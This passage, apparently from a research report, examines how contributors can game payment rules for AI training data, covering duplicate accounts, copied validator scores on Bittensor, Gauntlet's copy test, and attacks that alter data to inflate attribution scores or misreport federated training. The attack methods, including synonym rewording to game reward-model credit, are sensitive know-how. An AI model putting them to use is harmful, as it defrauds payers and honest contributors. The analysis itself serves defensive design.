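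Rationales could easily cause the same mistake. Suppose Ana reports two leaks worth 60 points in total and Ben reports an unrelated flaw worth 40, but both quote the same long conversation. The payer wrongly merges their work into one cluster worth 100 and gives each account 50. If Ana reports her leaks through two accounts, she has two of the three accounts in the cluster and gets 66.7 points, while Ben gets 33.3. Without clustering, she would have earned 60 with one account or two.

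Burnat and Davidson also added linking errors on purpose. Linking 40 per cent of the pairs that should have stayed separate raised the gain from altered copies from 0.96 to 2.46, above the 1.71 under plain Shapley pay. Deleting 40 per cent of the correct links raised it only to 1.13. With 20 per cent false links, dividing each cluster's pay by the number of examples instead of by account cut the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. The examples in this test had clear owners and stable counts, so dividing by examples may not work as well elsewhere.

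The best threshold also varies with the type of data. Burnat and Davidson repeated the test on small photographs and news articles, using 10 random seeds and four providers with 50 examples each. Under plain Shapley pay, altered copies brought a gain of 1.07 for photographs and 1.72 for articles. A threshold of at least 0.90 removed the gain for photographs. For articles, the threshold had to be 0.90 or lower to remove it, and at 0.95 or higher the gain was 1.78.

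The reversal happens because the test made its copies by adding a little random noise to the original embeddings. The image embeddings have an average length of about 28, so the noise barely changes their direction and a copy's similarity to its original stays near 0.9998. The text embeddings have length 1, so the same noise lowers the similarity to about 0.92, and a stricter threshold misses the copy.

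If the threshold is too low, unrelated accounts can end up in the same cluster. Even among articles on the same topic, nine pairs in ten have a similarity below about 0.26. But two accounts with 50 articles each have 2,500 pairs between them, so a few unusually close pairs can link them, and chains of such links can join all the accounts into one cluster. Burnat and Davidson use these properties of the embeddings to estimate a workable range, which is 0.84 to 0.92 for the news articles and 0.78 to 0.92 for a collection of film reviews. In the tests on film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 held the gain to 1.01, but the gain was 2.02 at 0.50 and 1.92 at 0.95.

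The method was tuned on the film reviews, so a second image collection, STL-10, was a better test of it. The method predicted that thresholds of 0.78 and above would work, and the gain was 1.00 from 0.80 upwards. Plain Shapley pay already gave the cheating provider no profit on these images, but clustering with a threshold of 0.65 or lower doubled the provider's pay.

### Reworded rationales

None of these experiments used real paraphrases. Adding noise to an embedding may imitate a small change in wording, but a contributor can also reorder an argument, replace its examples or ask a language model to rewrite it. Contributors already have access to language models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and reportedly lost their jobs for using AI.

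A simple rewrite may be easy to catch. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on watermarking AI-generated text, measured similarity on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. A language model's paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two texts that a model wrote for the same prompt scored 0.13. Repeated rewriting makes copies harder to catch. In *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for detecting AI-written text, the cosine distance between human texts and their paraphrases grew from 0.085 to 0.134 over successive rewrites.

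Other results suggest that a single similarity threshold would make many mistakes. *SPARTA* (2025), which used reworded questions to test image-analysis models, looked for the cosine threshold that best separated true paraphrases from false ones. About a third of the pairs accepted at that threshold were not paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025) evaluated embedding models on paraphrased versions of standard tests, and average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets. In a payment system, false matches would merge the work of unrelated people, and missed matches would let contributors get paid for repeating themselves.

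Better matching would reduce both errors. But even a perfect detector would put both versions of Ana's rationale in the same cluster as Dan's independent one, so the payer would still need to know who owns each account.

### Split reasons and identity checks

Text comparison is even less useful when a contributor splits an argument across accounts, because the parts don't have to resemble each other. Ana could explain under one name why a disclosure is harmful and under another why the usual exceptions don't apply. A similarity threshold low enough to link these two texts would probably also link many unrelated ones.

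A payer could combine the two methods by merging duplicates first and then paying per example. Burnat and Davidson describe their approach and the Faithful Group Shapley Value as complementary, though their experiments don't test the combination. Using both should discourage people from copying examples or spreading a dataset over several accounts, provided the payer divides mixed clusters correctly. It wouldn't stop Ana from cutting one argument into indispensable parts, because each part would still count as a new example.

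To link those parts, the payer needs evidence from outside the texts. Burnat and Davidson list account links, patterns of behaviour, licence records and formal identity checks as possible sources. With reliable identities, the payer can treat each person as one player. Ten honest reviewers who explain the same 60-point flaw can then earn 6 points each, instead of sharing a total of 1.17 under raw Banzhaf pay, and opening a second account earns a reviewer nothing extra.

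Writing can also reveal who owns an account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that publicly available language models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real people, and that each additional personal detail makes a match more likely. A payer could try the same on rationales, but these comments on a chatbot's answers probably contain fewer personal details than years of forum posts, and the contributor could have a model rewrite them to hide a distinctive style. A false match could also cost two honest people part of their pay.

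Formal checks are more reliable but more intrusive. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes identity checks and screen monitoring on Outlier, a platform where Scale AI's freelancers train AI systems. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in four European countries. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

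Even a perfect identity check won't help if Ana asks a friend to submit half of her reasoning, because both accounts belong to real, separate people. In the game with Dan's evidence, the two friends collect 40 points between them instead of the 30 Ana would have earned alone. A labelling firm could do the same with its employees' accounts, so the payer would need to know who works together as well as who everyone is.

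## Copying another contributor's work: payment by order, and the Bittensor network

Cal's copy reduces Ana's credit from 60 points to 30 under the Shapley value and to zero under leave-one-out, because a payer can't tell from v alone whose work was original. A payer who also knows which submission came first can credit the original before the copy.

### Crediting originals first

A random-order value averages over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, but lets the payer choose how likely each order is. If p(π) is the probability of order π, and πⁱ is the set of submissions that arrive before i in that order, submission i earns

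$$\psi_i=\sum_{\pi}p(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\pi^i\cup\{i\})-v(\pi^i)\bigr].$$

The payments always add up to the total value, because the gains within each order do.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to protect originals. The payer records which submissions derive from which others, and this record can't contain loops. The rule gives probability zero to every order that puts a copy before its original. Cal's copy then always joins a set that already includes Ana's rationale, so it adds nothing and he earns nothing.

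Suppose Dan has also explained the flaw independently. Only three of the six possible orders put Ana before Cal.

| Allowed order | Who adds the 60 points |
|---|---|
| Ana, Cal, Dan | Ana |
| Ana, Dan, Cal | Ana |
| Dan, Ana, Cal | Dan |

If these orders are equally likely, Ana earns 40 points, Dan 20 and Cal nothing. Cal no longer has a reason to copy, but his copy still moves 10 points from Dan, who would have earned 30 without it, to Ana. She could get the same 40 points by opening a second account, resubmitting her own rationale and declaring it a copy. Replication also earned her 40 under the ordinary Shapley value.

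The second part of the method, soft weights, can fix this. Each contributor i has a weight λᵢ, and a larger weight makes a later arrival more likely. The payer fills the order from the back. The candidates for place t, a set Mₜ, are the remaining submissions that no other remaining submission derives from. The probability of an allowed order is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k},$$

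where πₜ is the submission in place t. The factor |Mₜ|, the number of candidates, ensures that equal weights make all allowed orders equally likely. If Ana and Dan have weight 1 and Cal has weight 4, the three orders in the table have probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. Ana then earns 33.3 points and Dan 26.7. As Cal's weight grows, both approach the 30 points they would have earned without him.

A payer who is certain Cal's work is an exact copy could delete it. The method is more useful for derived work that adds something new. If Cal's version improves on Ana's and Dan's by 10 points and always comes last, he earns 10.

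Lee and colleagues tested the rule on images from eight providers with 100 examples each. One provider copied half its examples from the original owner and half from a provider of altered versions. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, while the order-based rule could give it a negative value. Extra copies could still improve the classifier's accuracy when it had seen only about ten images per class.

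A strict order works badly when later work completes earlier work. Suppose Dan reads Ana's reasoning and then finds the evidence it needs. If the payer records his evidence as derived from her reasoning, the only allowed order is Ana and then Dan. Her reasoning adds nothing by itself and his evidence adds 60, so he gets all the money. This follows because Lee and colleagues require that, when every member of a group is necessary, only members whose work has no successor in the group earn credit. A payer should therefore apply the order to copies but not to work that builds on someone else's idea, though the two can be hard to tell apart.

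### Who came first?

The payer also has to get the order right. Suppose Ana and Dan both claim to have found the flaw. Ana earns 60 if the payer decides that she came first, 30 if they worked independently, and 0 if Dan came first. Submission times are weak evidence, since Cal could read Ana's draft and submit it before she does.

Lee and colleagues describe the record of who came before whom as an input to the model, not an observed fact. They suggest changing one of these order relations at a time to see how much the results change. In a test that assigned credit to 12 personal characteristics in a model of income, most single changes shifted the overall result by less than 5 per cent, but a few shifted it much more. A payer can use this check to decide which claims to investigate, but not to determine who is telling the truth.

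Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, allow for doubt by making wrong orders less likely instead of forbidding them. Their example of an awkward cut-off is the NeurIPS 2026 conference, which treats papers from before 1 March 2026 as prior work and later ones as concurrent, even if they appeared only two days apart. In the generalised rule, the payer sets a strength ω for each claim that one submission should precede another. With equal soft weights, the probability of an order is

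$$p(\pi)\propto e^{-\kappa V(\pi)},$$

where V(π) is the total strength of the claims that the order violates and κ sets the size of the penalty. At κ = 0 this is the ordinary Shapley value. If the claims contain no loops, a very large κ brings back the strict rule.

With only Ana and Cal, a penalty of κω = ln 4 makes Ana four times as likely as Cal to come first, so she earns 48 points and he earns 12. This is a compromise, because Cal gets 12 points he didn't earn if he copied Ana, but 18 fewer than under equal treatment if he made the discovery independently.

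The generalised rule also accepts contradictory evidence, such as records that put Ana before Cal, Cal before Dan and Dan before Ana. But the data don't determine the right κ. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a range of valuations, which is reasonable for research, but a payer still has to choose one.

### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work in its own token, TAO. It consists of separate markets called subnets (Lui and Sun, *Bittensor Protocol*, 2025). In each subnet, miners do a task, such as answering prompts, and validators score their work. Validators hold a stake of tokens, and a larger stake gives their scores more influence.

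The network pays validators for agreeing with one another, not for their marginal contribution. It takes the stake-weighted median of their scores for each miner as the consensus and reduces any higher score to that level. A validator's new claim on the dividends linked to a miner is its share of these reduced scores, weighted by stake. A validator therefore shrinks its claim by scoring a miner below the consensus and gains nothing by scoring one above it. Suppose the consensus gives two miners 0.6 and 0.4, while an honest validator gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The network counts only 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 of the honest validator's scores, but it counts the full 1.0 for a validator that copies the consensus.

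Copying was easy because the scores were public. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers waited for the other scores, calculated the median and submitted it. They earned more per token than any single honest validator and avoided the cost of evaluating miners. Leave-one-out credit would have paid nothing for such a score, because adding a copy of the median doesn't change the median.

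*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, considers identifying copiers by looking for scores that repeat another validator's after a delay. In its example, two validators' scores each resemble a delayed copy of the other's. A validator could also briefly publish many different scores to make everyone else look like a copier later, and an honest validator with a slow connection might be accused unfairly.

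Opentensor therefore proposed hiding the scores, through a procedure called commit-reveal. Each validator first publishes a hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, computed from its scores together with a random number. Without the random number, the same scores would always produce the same hash, so a copier could recognise them. After the deadline, the validator publishes the scores and the number, and the network checks that they match the hash. The validator can't change its scores in between, and a copier sees only old ones.

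A loophole in the early version let validators watch others reveal their scores and then decide whether revealing their own would be profitable. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the network now encrypts the scores and unlocks them automatically. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* gives a default delay of about 72 minutes. The two documents conflict on whether the feature is on by default for new subnets.

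### How well hiding the scores works

Opentensor tested the remedy by adding an artificial copier with 5 per cent of the stake to historical data from 30 subnets. On 20 of them, a long enough delay reduced the copier's dividend per token below the median validator's. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. On the other ten, no delay tested was enough.

Even on the 20 successful subnets, copying was worthwhile. A token holder who doesn't want to evaluate miners can delegate the tokens to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18 per cent of the dividends. Copying therefore beats delegating until the copier's dividend falls below 82 per cent of the median, and it didn't fall that far on any subnet. On five subnets where the delay worked relatively well, the copier still earned about 95 per cent of the median. A shorter account of the study (Liu, Yu and Steeves, in *Poster*) gives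 the reduction in the copier's relative dividend as 0 to 11 per cent, depending on the subnet.

The main difficulty with hiding scores is that old ones remain useful to copiers when miners' performance changes slowly. Bittensor acknowledges that hiding scores can't stop copying if the rankings are too stable. Longer delays also mean that good new miners are recognized later, and the network may remove them before any scores for them count.

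Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) tests whether changing how quickly validators build up claims on each miner's dividends increases the copier's losses. On historical data, this adjustment shortened the delay needed on eight subnets but left others unprotected. In a simulation where one miner's performance changed slightly, the adjustment hurt the copier at first but helped it from the eighth round on.

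Evidence from live use is thin. In The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, a staking company says that copiers no longer earn noticeably more than honest validators, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the claim. Lui and Sun analysed data from 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that validators' rewards correlated with stake at 0.80 to 0.95 and with agreement at only about 0.50. That suggests good evaluation had a limited effect on pay, although it doesn't show how many validators were copying.

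### Gauntlet: paying for a fall in loss

Gauntlet, a payment system that ran on one Bittensor subnet, comes closer to marginal-contribution pay. Its participants, called peers, jointly train a language model over the internet. In each round, a peer trains on some text and uploads a proposed change to the model's parameters. Other peers can read the upload, so they can copy it.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, score each update by how much it reduces the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors:

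$$\mathrm{LossScore}_p=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\eta\Delta_p,D).$$

Here θ is the current model, Δₚ is peer p's update, η is a small step size and D is a random sample of training text. A validator can calculate this by running the model before and after applying the update, without retraining it.

The score is the update's marginal contribution when none of the round's other updates are present. This corresponds to a semivalue with all its weight on the empty set, which protects least against copying. If Ana, Dan and Cal submitted identical updates worth 60 points, each would score 60. A copy doesn't lower the original's raw score, but a peer who submitted the same update from ten accounts would receive that score ten times.

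Raw scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks the peers it tests and keeps a running rating of each. It then pays each peer in proportion to the square of the gap between its final score and the lowest one. An account 10 points above the lowest gets 100 shares, while ten accounts 1 point above it get 10 between them. This discourages people from splitting their computers among many weak accounts. It doesn't discourage copying, because a second account with the same strong update gets another 100 shares.

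To expose copiers, Gauntlet assigns each account its own text for the round. Training on a text should reduce the loss on that text more than on a random sample. A running score μ records whether it does:

$$\mu_p\leftarrow\gamma\mu_p+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl[\mathrm{LossScore}_p(D_p)-\mathrm{LossScore}_p(D_{\mathrm{rand}})\bigr],$$

where Dₚ is the assigned text, D_rand is the random sample and γ controls how slowly the record changes. The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less. Gauntlet multiplies μ by the peer's rating. If Cal uploads Ana's update, it should help no more on his text than on random text, so his positive and negative results should roughly cancel and leave him with almost no score. The same applies to Ana's second account, which has a different assignment from her first. The payer doesn't need to know who came first or who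 owns the accounts.

The test uses only the sign of the difference, not its size, so Cal might pass by adding a little training on his own text to Ana's update. Lidin and colleagues simulated an ordinary peer, one that trained on twice as much text, and one that had fallen behind the shared model. The ratings separated all three, but the simulations did not include copiers.

They also used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, combining the updates of the 15 top-scoring peers in each round. Anyone could join, and peers earned real tokens. The model scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the same as a conventionally trained model. On two other tests, the two models' scores were within half a percentage point of each other.

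*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run, in which at least 70 peers trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag it scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B, 80.6 per cent against 84.3. This time the texts assigned to different peers could overlap, which should make copying harder to detect, because Ana's update could also help on Cal's text.

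On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet used 16.9 of the updates. The rejected updates included suspected copies, poor work and submissions beyond the limit of 20 per round. The runs show that open participation and pay for measured improvement can produce a good model, but Lidin and colleagues don't report how many copiers the copying test caught or missed, or how many honest peers it wrongly flagged.

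Covenant AI, the company behind the larger run, left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network and suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Steeves denied suspending the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

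### Reviewers who can see each other's rationales

A developer can prevent the simplest form of copying by hiding rationales until everyone has submitted. This should work better for rationales than for Bittensor scores, because a rationale about last week's conversation may be useless for this week's. Reviewers could still easily reuse criticisms of recurring flaws. A developer who runs the platform doesn't need a blockchain to keep submissions secret, but published hashes would help reviewers who don't trust the developer. For example, Ana could use one to prove later that she had written her rationale before the deadline.

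Sealed rounds also make the order easier to establish. The payer can treat all submissions in one round as independent and rank later copies after them. Ana and Dan then earn 30 points each, even if Dan submitted an hour after Ana, and Cal earns nothing for copying them once the round is unsealed. Sealing doesn't stop Ana from profiting by submitting her rationale twice in the same round, and it doesn't help if Cal gets her draft privately.

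If rationales stay secret, Dan can't supply the missing evidence for an argument he hasn't read. The developer could open the rationales after a sealed round and invite additions. It should then average the payments for Ana's reasoning and Dan's evidence over both orders, which gives each of them 30. It should use a strict order only for copies.

Gauntlet's test is harder to adapt. A developer could assign each reviewer different conversations and check whether that reviewer's rationales improve the model most on the assigned ones. But a clear explanation of a general privacy rule might improve the model equally on all conversations, so its honest author would look like a copier. It would be safer to treat a failed test as a reason to inspect the reviewer's whole batch of work than to deduct pay automatically.

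## Submissions and reports built to raise the measured contribution

Splitting, replication and copying all change the list of submissions. A contributor with one account and original work can instead target the measurement by building a submission that scores well whether or not it helps. The payer can also distort the measurement to save money or favour somebody. The experiments on these tactics used image classifiers, simple prediction models and small language models, so applying their results to a rationale scored by its effect on a reward model requires inference.

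### Data altered to earn more credit

Retraining a model for every set of submissions takes a lot of compute, so a payer may use a data attribution method, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies how a supplier could exploit these estimates.

In this scenario, a developer buys data in two rounds. All suppliers are honest in the first round. In the second, an attacker supplies a small batch alongside new honest data, and the developer retrains the model on everything. For each test example, the developer finds the k training examples with the highest attribution scores (k is 100 in the experiments) and pays the same amount for each. The attacker's share of the money therefore equals its share of these top k places.

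The attacker can't see the developer's training data, test data or attribution scores, or look inside the model. It starts with real examples and makes only small changes, because the developer would notice large ones. But most of the first round's data stays in use, so what the attacker learns about the old model also applies to the new one.

In the first method, the Shadow Attack, the attacker must know what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains its models. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data and adjusts its examples until they score highly on those models. Models trained in similar ways on similar data tend to respond to the same features, so the same changes usually raise the scores on the real model too.

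The second method, the Outlier Attack, only requires the attacker to submit inputs to the developer's current model and see its predictions. The attacker alters each example to make the model less confident of the correct label, but doesn't change the label itself. A false label would be easier to detect and would probably earn negative credit.

Unusual examples earn more because many attribution methods rely on gradients. The gradient g of an example describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its error on that example. For the influence function, a standard attribution method, the size of training example j's score on a test example is

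$$|\tau_j|=\bigl|g_{\mathrm{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_j\bigr|,$$

where H describes how the gradients themselves change with the parameters. Doubling g_j doubles the score. An example that the model already handles well has a small gradient, while one that confuses it usually has a large gradient.

An example altered to score highly on the old model keeps most of its advantage after the model is retrained on the altered data, because changing one example has little effect on the scores when the training set is large. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, altering one of n training examples shifts the scores by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

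The table gives the manipulation gain, which is the attacker's pay with altered data divided by its pay with the original data.

| Task and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), logistic regression | Influence function | 4.56 | 6.44 |
| Handwritten digits (a smaller set), simple neural network | Data Shapley | 2.86 | 1.95 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), image network | TRAK | 4.17 | 5.96 |
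| Small photographs, larger image network | TRAK | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | not tested | 2.63 |

TRAK is another gradient-based method, while Data Shapley estimates the Shapley value of each example. Wang and colleagues describe the Shadow Attack as inflating pay "by at least 200%", but that figure is the ratio in the table, so the smallest gain is roughly a doubling. The attack also worked when the attacker guessed the model's design slightly wrong. When the attacker substituted a smaller network for the larger image network, the gain fell only from 2.17 to 2.06.

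Random changes of the same size barely affected pay on MNIST, but on the photographs they raised the attacker's share from 0.95 to 1.25 per cent, a factor of 1.32. Random noise may therefore account for part of the Outlier Attack's 1.85-fold gain there.

The Shakespeare experiment is the closest to written feedback. The attacker altered 20 of the 6,274 training texts with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms. The attacker's share of the pay rose from 0.35 to 0.92 per cent. The altered texts gained top places for 39 per cent of the test examples and lost them for 15 per cent.

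### What a confusing rationale could earn

The usual training loss for reward models suggests that a similar trick could work on them, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. When an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). Its slope with respect to the score gap r(A) − r(B) has magnitude 1 − σ(r(A) − r(B)). This magnitude is 0.1 if the model already gives A a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 0.8 if it gives A only a 20 per cent chance. Other things being equal, a gradient-based rule would score the second comparison eight times as high.

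The higher score may be deserved, because correct judgements that the model gets wrong are worth buying. But if the reward model takes the rationale as input along with the answers, Ana could raise her score without adding a new reason. She could replace ordinary words in a sound rationale with odd synonyms until the model gave her verdict a lower probability.

Annotators usually see a chatbot's answers but not the reward model's scores, so it is harder for them to tailor submissions to raise their measured contribution. Itemised payments would help Ana do this by letting her compare what different versions of her rationales earned. The payer could withhold the breakdown, but honest contributors would then have trouble checking their pay.

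A payer who suspects this trick could retrain the reward model without Ana's batch. If her high score came only from large gradients, removing the batch should do little harm to the model. The test isn't conclusive, because a rationale that overlaps with others can be valuable even when removing it changes nothing. Retraining also may not catch every altered submission, because both attacks raised pay under Data Shapley too, which values data by the performance of models trained with and without it.

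### Synthetic data that fills a gap

A contributor can also invent data of a kind that the payer's test rewards. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, demonstrated this in federated learning, where organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every participant trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. Some Shapley-style methods score an update g by how much it improves the current model w:

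$$\Delta(g)=U(w+g)-U(w),$$

where U measures performance. They then combine the scores from all rounds, so a small advantage in each round adds up. Gauntlet's loss score has the same form.

The attacker adds a few artificial examples to its real data, from classes that are rare or missing there. It compares the last two versions of the shared model to see which way training is heading, then adjusts the artificial examples so they push the model in the same direction by a similar amount. The resulting update looks ordinary in the server's outlier checks.

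Gao and colleagues found that the attacker's credit increased while accuracy stayed about the same across the datasets, models and scoring methods they tried. In one illustration, the attacker's share of the credit rose, most honest participants' shares fell, and a few stayed level or rose slightly.

A contributor of rationales might do the equivalent by noticing that the payer's test contains many questions about medical privacy and asking a language model to write rationales about them. This is an inference from experiments in a different setting. The behaviour isn't always harmful, since developers want contributors to cover neglected subjects, so the payer would have to check whether the extra rationales improve the reward model on new cases or only raise the contributor's share.

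### Misreporting during the evaluation

In federated learning, participants also carry out part of the valuation. To calculate Shapley values, the server needs models trained on many different sets of data. It might ask Ana to train again with only half of her data, but it can't verify whether she does. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how she can profit from cheating when she retrains. The final model has already been trained by then, so her cheating affects only the payments.

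The attack works against linear payment rules, which include leave-one-out credit, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. Any such rule can be written as a weighted sum of the values of the sets that the payer tests:

$$\phi_i=\sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S).$$

When S appears more valuable, participant i earns more if the weight β_i(S) is positive and less if it is negative. Under the Shapley value, the weight on a partial set is positive when i's share of the data in the set exceeds i's share of all the data, and negative when it is smaller.

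Suppose Ana has two batches of data and Dan has one. The batches don't overlap and each is worth 20 points, so all three together are worth 60. The payer calculates a Shapley value for each batch and pays Ana the sum of the values for her two. When the payer asks her to train on one of her batches alone, she secretly uses both. When it asks her to combine one batch with Dan's, she sends a useless update.

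| Set the payer wants to test | Weight in Ana's pay | True value | Value after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first batch | +1/6 | 20 | 40 |
| Ana's second batch | +1/6 | 20 | 40 |
| Both of Ana's batches | +1/3 | 40 | 40 |
| Dan's batch | −1/3 | 20 | 20 |
| Ana's first batch and Dan's | −1/6 | 40 | 20 |
| Ana's second batch and Dan's | −1/6 | 40 | 20 |
| All three batches | +2/3 | 60 | 60 |
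| **Ana's pay** | | **40** | **53.3** |

Ana's pay rises by a third, and Dan's falls from 20 points to 6.7. Leave-one-out credit is easier to exploit. When the payer removes one of Ana's batches, she can also sabotage the other. Each batch then appears to be worth 40 points, and her total doubles to 80.

In experiments on several federated learning tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 77 per cent on average and its leave-one-out credit by 97 per cent. They used the same two tactics, training on the attacker's entire dataset to raise a set's value and corrupting the data to lower it.

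Hiding which set the server is testing isn't a reliable defence. Even if Ana doesn't know whether Dan is taking part, she can estimate the average weight for each request and cheat according to its sign. Under leave-one-out credit, she wouldn't need to estimate it, because when the server asks her to omit one of her batches, she knows that a low result will increase her pay.

### Making honest reports the best strategy

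Zheng and colleagues take their standard of truthfulness from auction theory. Given a participant's beliefs about what the others will report, honest training must maximise the participant's own expected value and minimise the expected total for everyone else. The second requirement matters when rewards depend on relative values, because a participant could then gain by lowering the others' values.

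They prove that a linear rule meets this standard if and only if its weights satisfy two conditions for every partial set S that contains any of participant i's data:

- If S contains only some of i's data, S has zero weight in i's pay and in the combined pay of the others.
- If S contains all of i's data, its weight in i's pay is zero or positive, and its weight in the combined pay of the others is zero or negative.

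The conditions don't cover sets with none of i's data, because i can't affect their results. The first condition removes any reward for misreporting when the payer asks for part of a dataset, and the second gives participants a reason to do their best when the payer asks for all of it. The proof assumes that each participant believes its full, genuine dataset will produce the best result. Zheng and colleagues argue that a participant who knew of better data would already have used it to train the final model.

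Truth-Shapley, the rule they propose, works in two steps. It first treats each participant's entire dataset as one player and calculates ordinary Shapley values. A similar calculation then divides each participant's total among its batches, but it can't change the total. In the example, Ana's dataset adds 40 points if it comes before Dan's and 60 − 20 if it comes after, so her pay is

$$\tfrac12\times 40+\tfrac12\times(60-20)=40.$$

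The only partial set she helps to train in this calculation is her complete dataset, which has a positive weight, so sabotage would cost her money. Zheng and colleagues report that in their experiments Truth-Shapley was robust to the attack and useful for selecting data and allocating rewards.

Treating each participant as one player provides this protection but brings back the shell company attack. The remedy for that attack, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, adds up the values of a supplier's individual examples, the same kind of sum that Ana exploited in the table. It is the only rule that meets its underlying conditions, and it isn't truthful by the standard of Zheng and colleagues, so no rule can offer both protections along with the usual Shapley conditions.

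The conflict disappears if the payer has the data. Zheng and colleagues point out that a server with all the datasets can retrain the models itself. Most developers receive the full text of every rationale, so they could do the same. The danger would return if, for example, a hospital's reviewers quoted patient records in their rationales and the hospital shared only model updates. A labelling firm could cheat in a similar way if the developer trusted the firm's own tests of how much its work was worth. Both cases are inferences, since the experiments didn't involve rationales or reward models.

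Truth-Shapley is truthful only in a narrow sense, because it encourages participants to use whatever data they think will maximise v, even if that data is artificial or suits the test better than it suits real users.

### A payer who chooses the value function

A payer can also choose a value function v that serves its own interests. Diehl and Wilson use the term "ambiguity set" for a collection of value functions that a payer could reasonably defend, and they examine three such sets.

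The first comes from models trained on very little data. A standard linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. The payer could use a different method for these small sets or declare them worthless, and such choices are easy to overlook. The software for OpenDataVal, the benchmark of valuation methods, ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default.

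Suppose Ana and Dan explain the same 60-point flaw and Ben reports an unrelated one worth 40. Ordinary Shapley pay is 30 points each for Ana and Dan and 40 for Ben. Now suppose the payer decides that one person's rationales can't support a reliable model, and so values each submission at 0 on its own. Ben's pay rises to 46.7 points and Ana and Dan drop to 26.7 each, even though the submissions and the final model are the same.

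The second ambiguity set contains different scales for the same performance score. Suppose a model's average squared error is 100 without new data, 25 with Ana's data, 100 with Ben's data, and 0 with both. If v measures the reduction in squared error, the Shapley value gives Ana 87.5 per cent of the pay and Ben 12.5 per cent. The payer could instead use the square root of the error, which ranks models in the same order. The errors are then 10, 5, 10 and 0, so Ana's share falls to 75 per cent and Ben's doubles to 25 per cent.

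The third covers the relative cost of different mistakes. A classifier that flags harmful answers can miss some and raise false alarms about others. Net benefit combines the two in a single score:

$$\mathrm{NB}=T-\frac{p}{1-p}F,$$

where T is the share of harmful answers it catches, F is the share of harmless answers it flags, and p sets the relative cost of a false alarm. Suppose Ana's rationales raise T by 12 percentage points and F by 6, while Ben's raise T by 6 and leave F alone. At p = 0.5, each contribution is worth 6 points. At p = 0.6, a false alarm costs 1.5 times as much, so Ana's contribution is worth only 3 points and Ben's is still worth 6.

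To measure how far a payer could move someone's pay, Diehl and Wilson compare the most and least favourable value functions in a set 𝒰:

$$\mathrm{range}(\mathcal U;F)=\max_{U,U'\in\mathcal U}\bigl[F(\psi(U);P)-F(\psi(U');P)\bigr].$$

ψ(U) is the list of credits under value function U, and F measures how favorable those credits are to a chosen person or group P. For payments, F is scaled so that the average data point earns 1.

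They applied this measure to three classification datasets and two regression datasets. On the credit dataset, the payer could move the median data point's Shapley pay by about 5 times the average payment, and some points' pay by as much as 15 times, just by changing how small sets were treated. In this test, the payer could set the threshold for a "small" set anywhere up to a tenth of the dataset.

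The choice of value function also changed the rankings. Across all datasets and ambiguity sets, it determined whether 2 to 5 per cent of the data points fell into the lowest tenth, which a developer might discard. Diehl and Wilson tested random groups containing a tenth of the data and found that individual gains and losses didn't simply cancel out. A payer could therefore favour a chosen group as well as a chosen person.

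Finding the value function that most favours a chosen group can take little computation. A semivalue combines average results for sets of each size, so the payer can store these averages and replace those for small sets without retraining any models. For net benefit, total credit changes linearly with the penalty for a false alarm, so the most favourable penalty is at one end of the defensible range.

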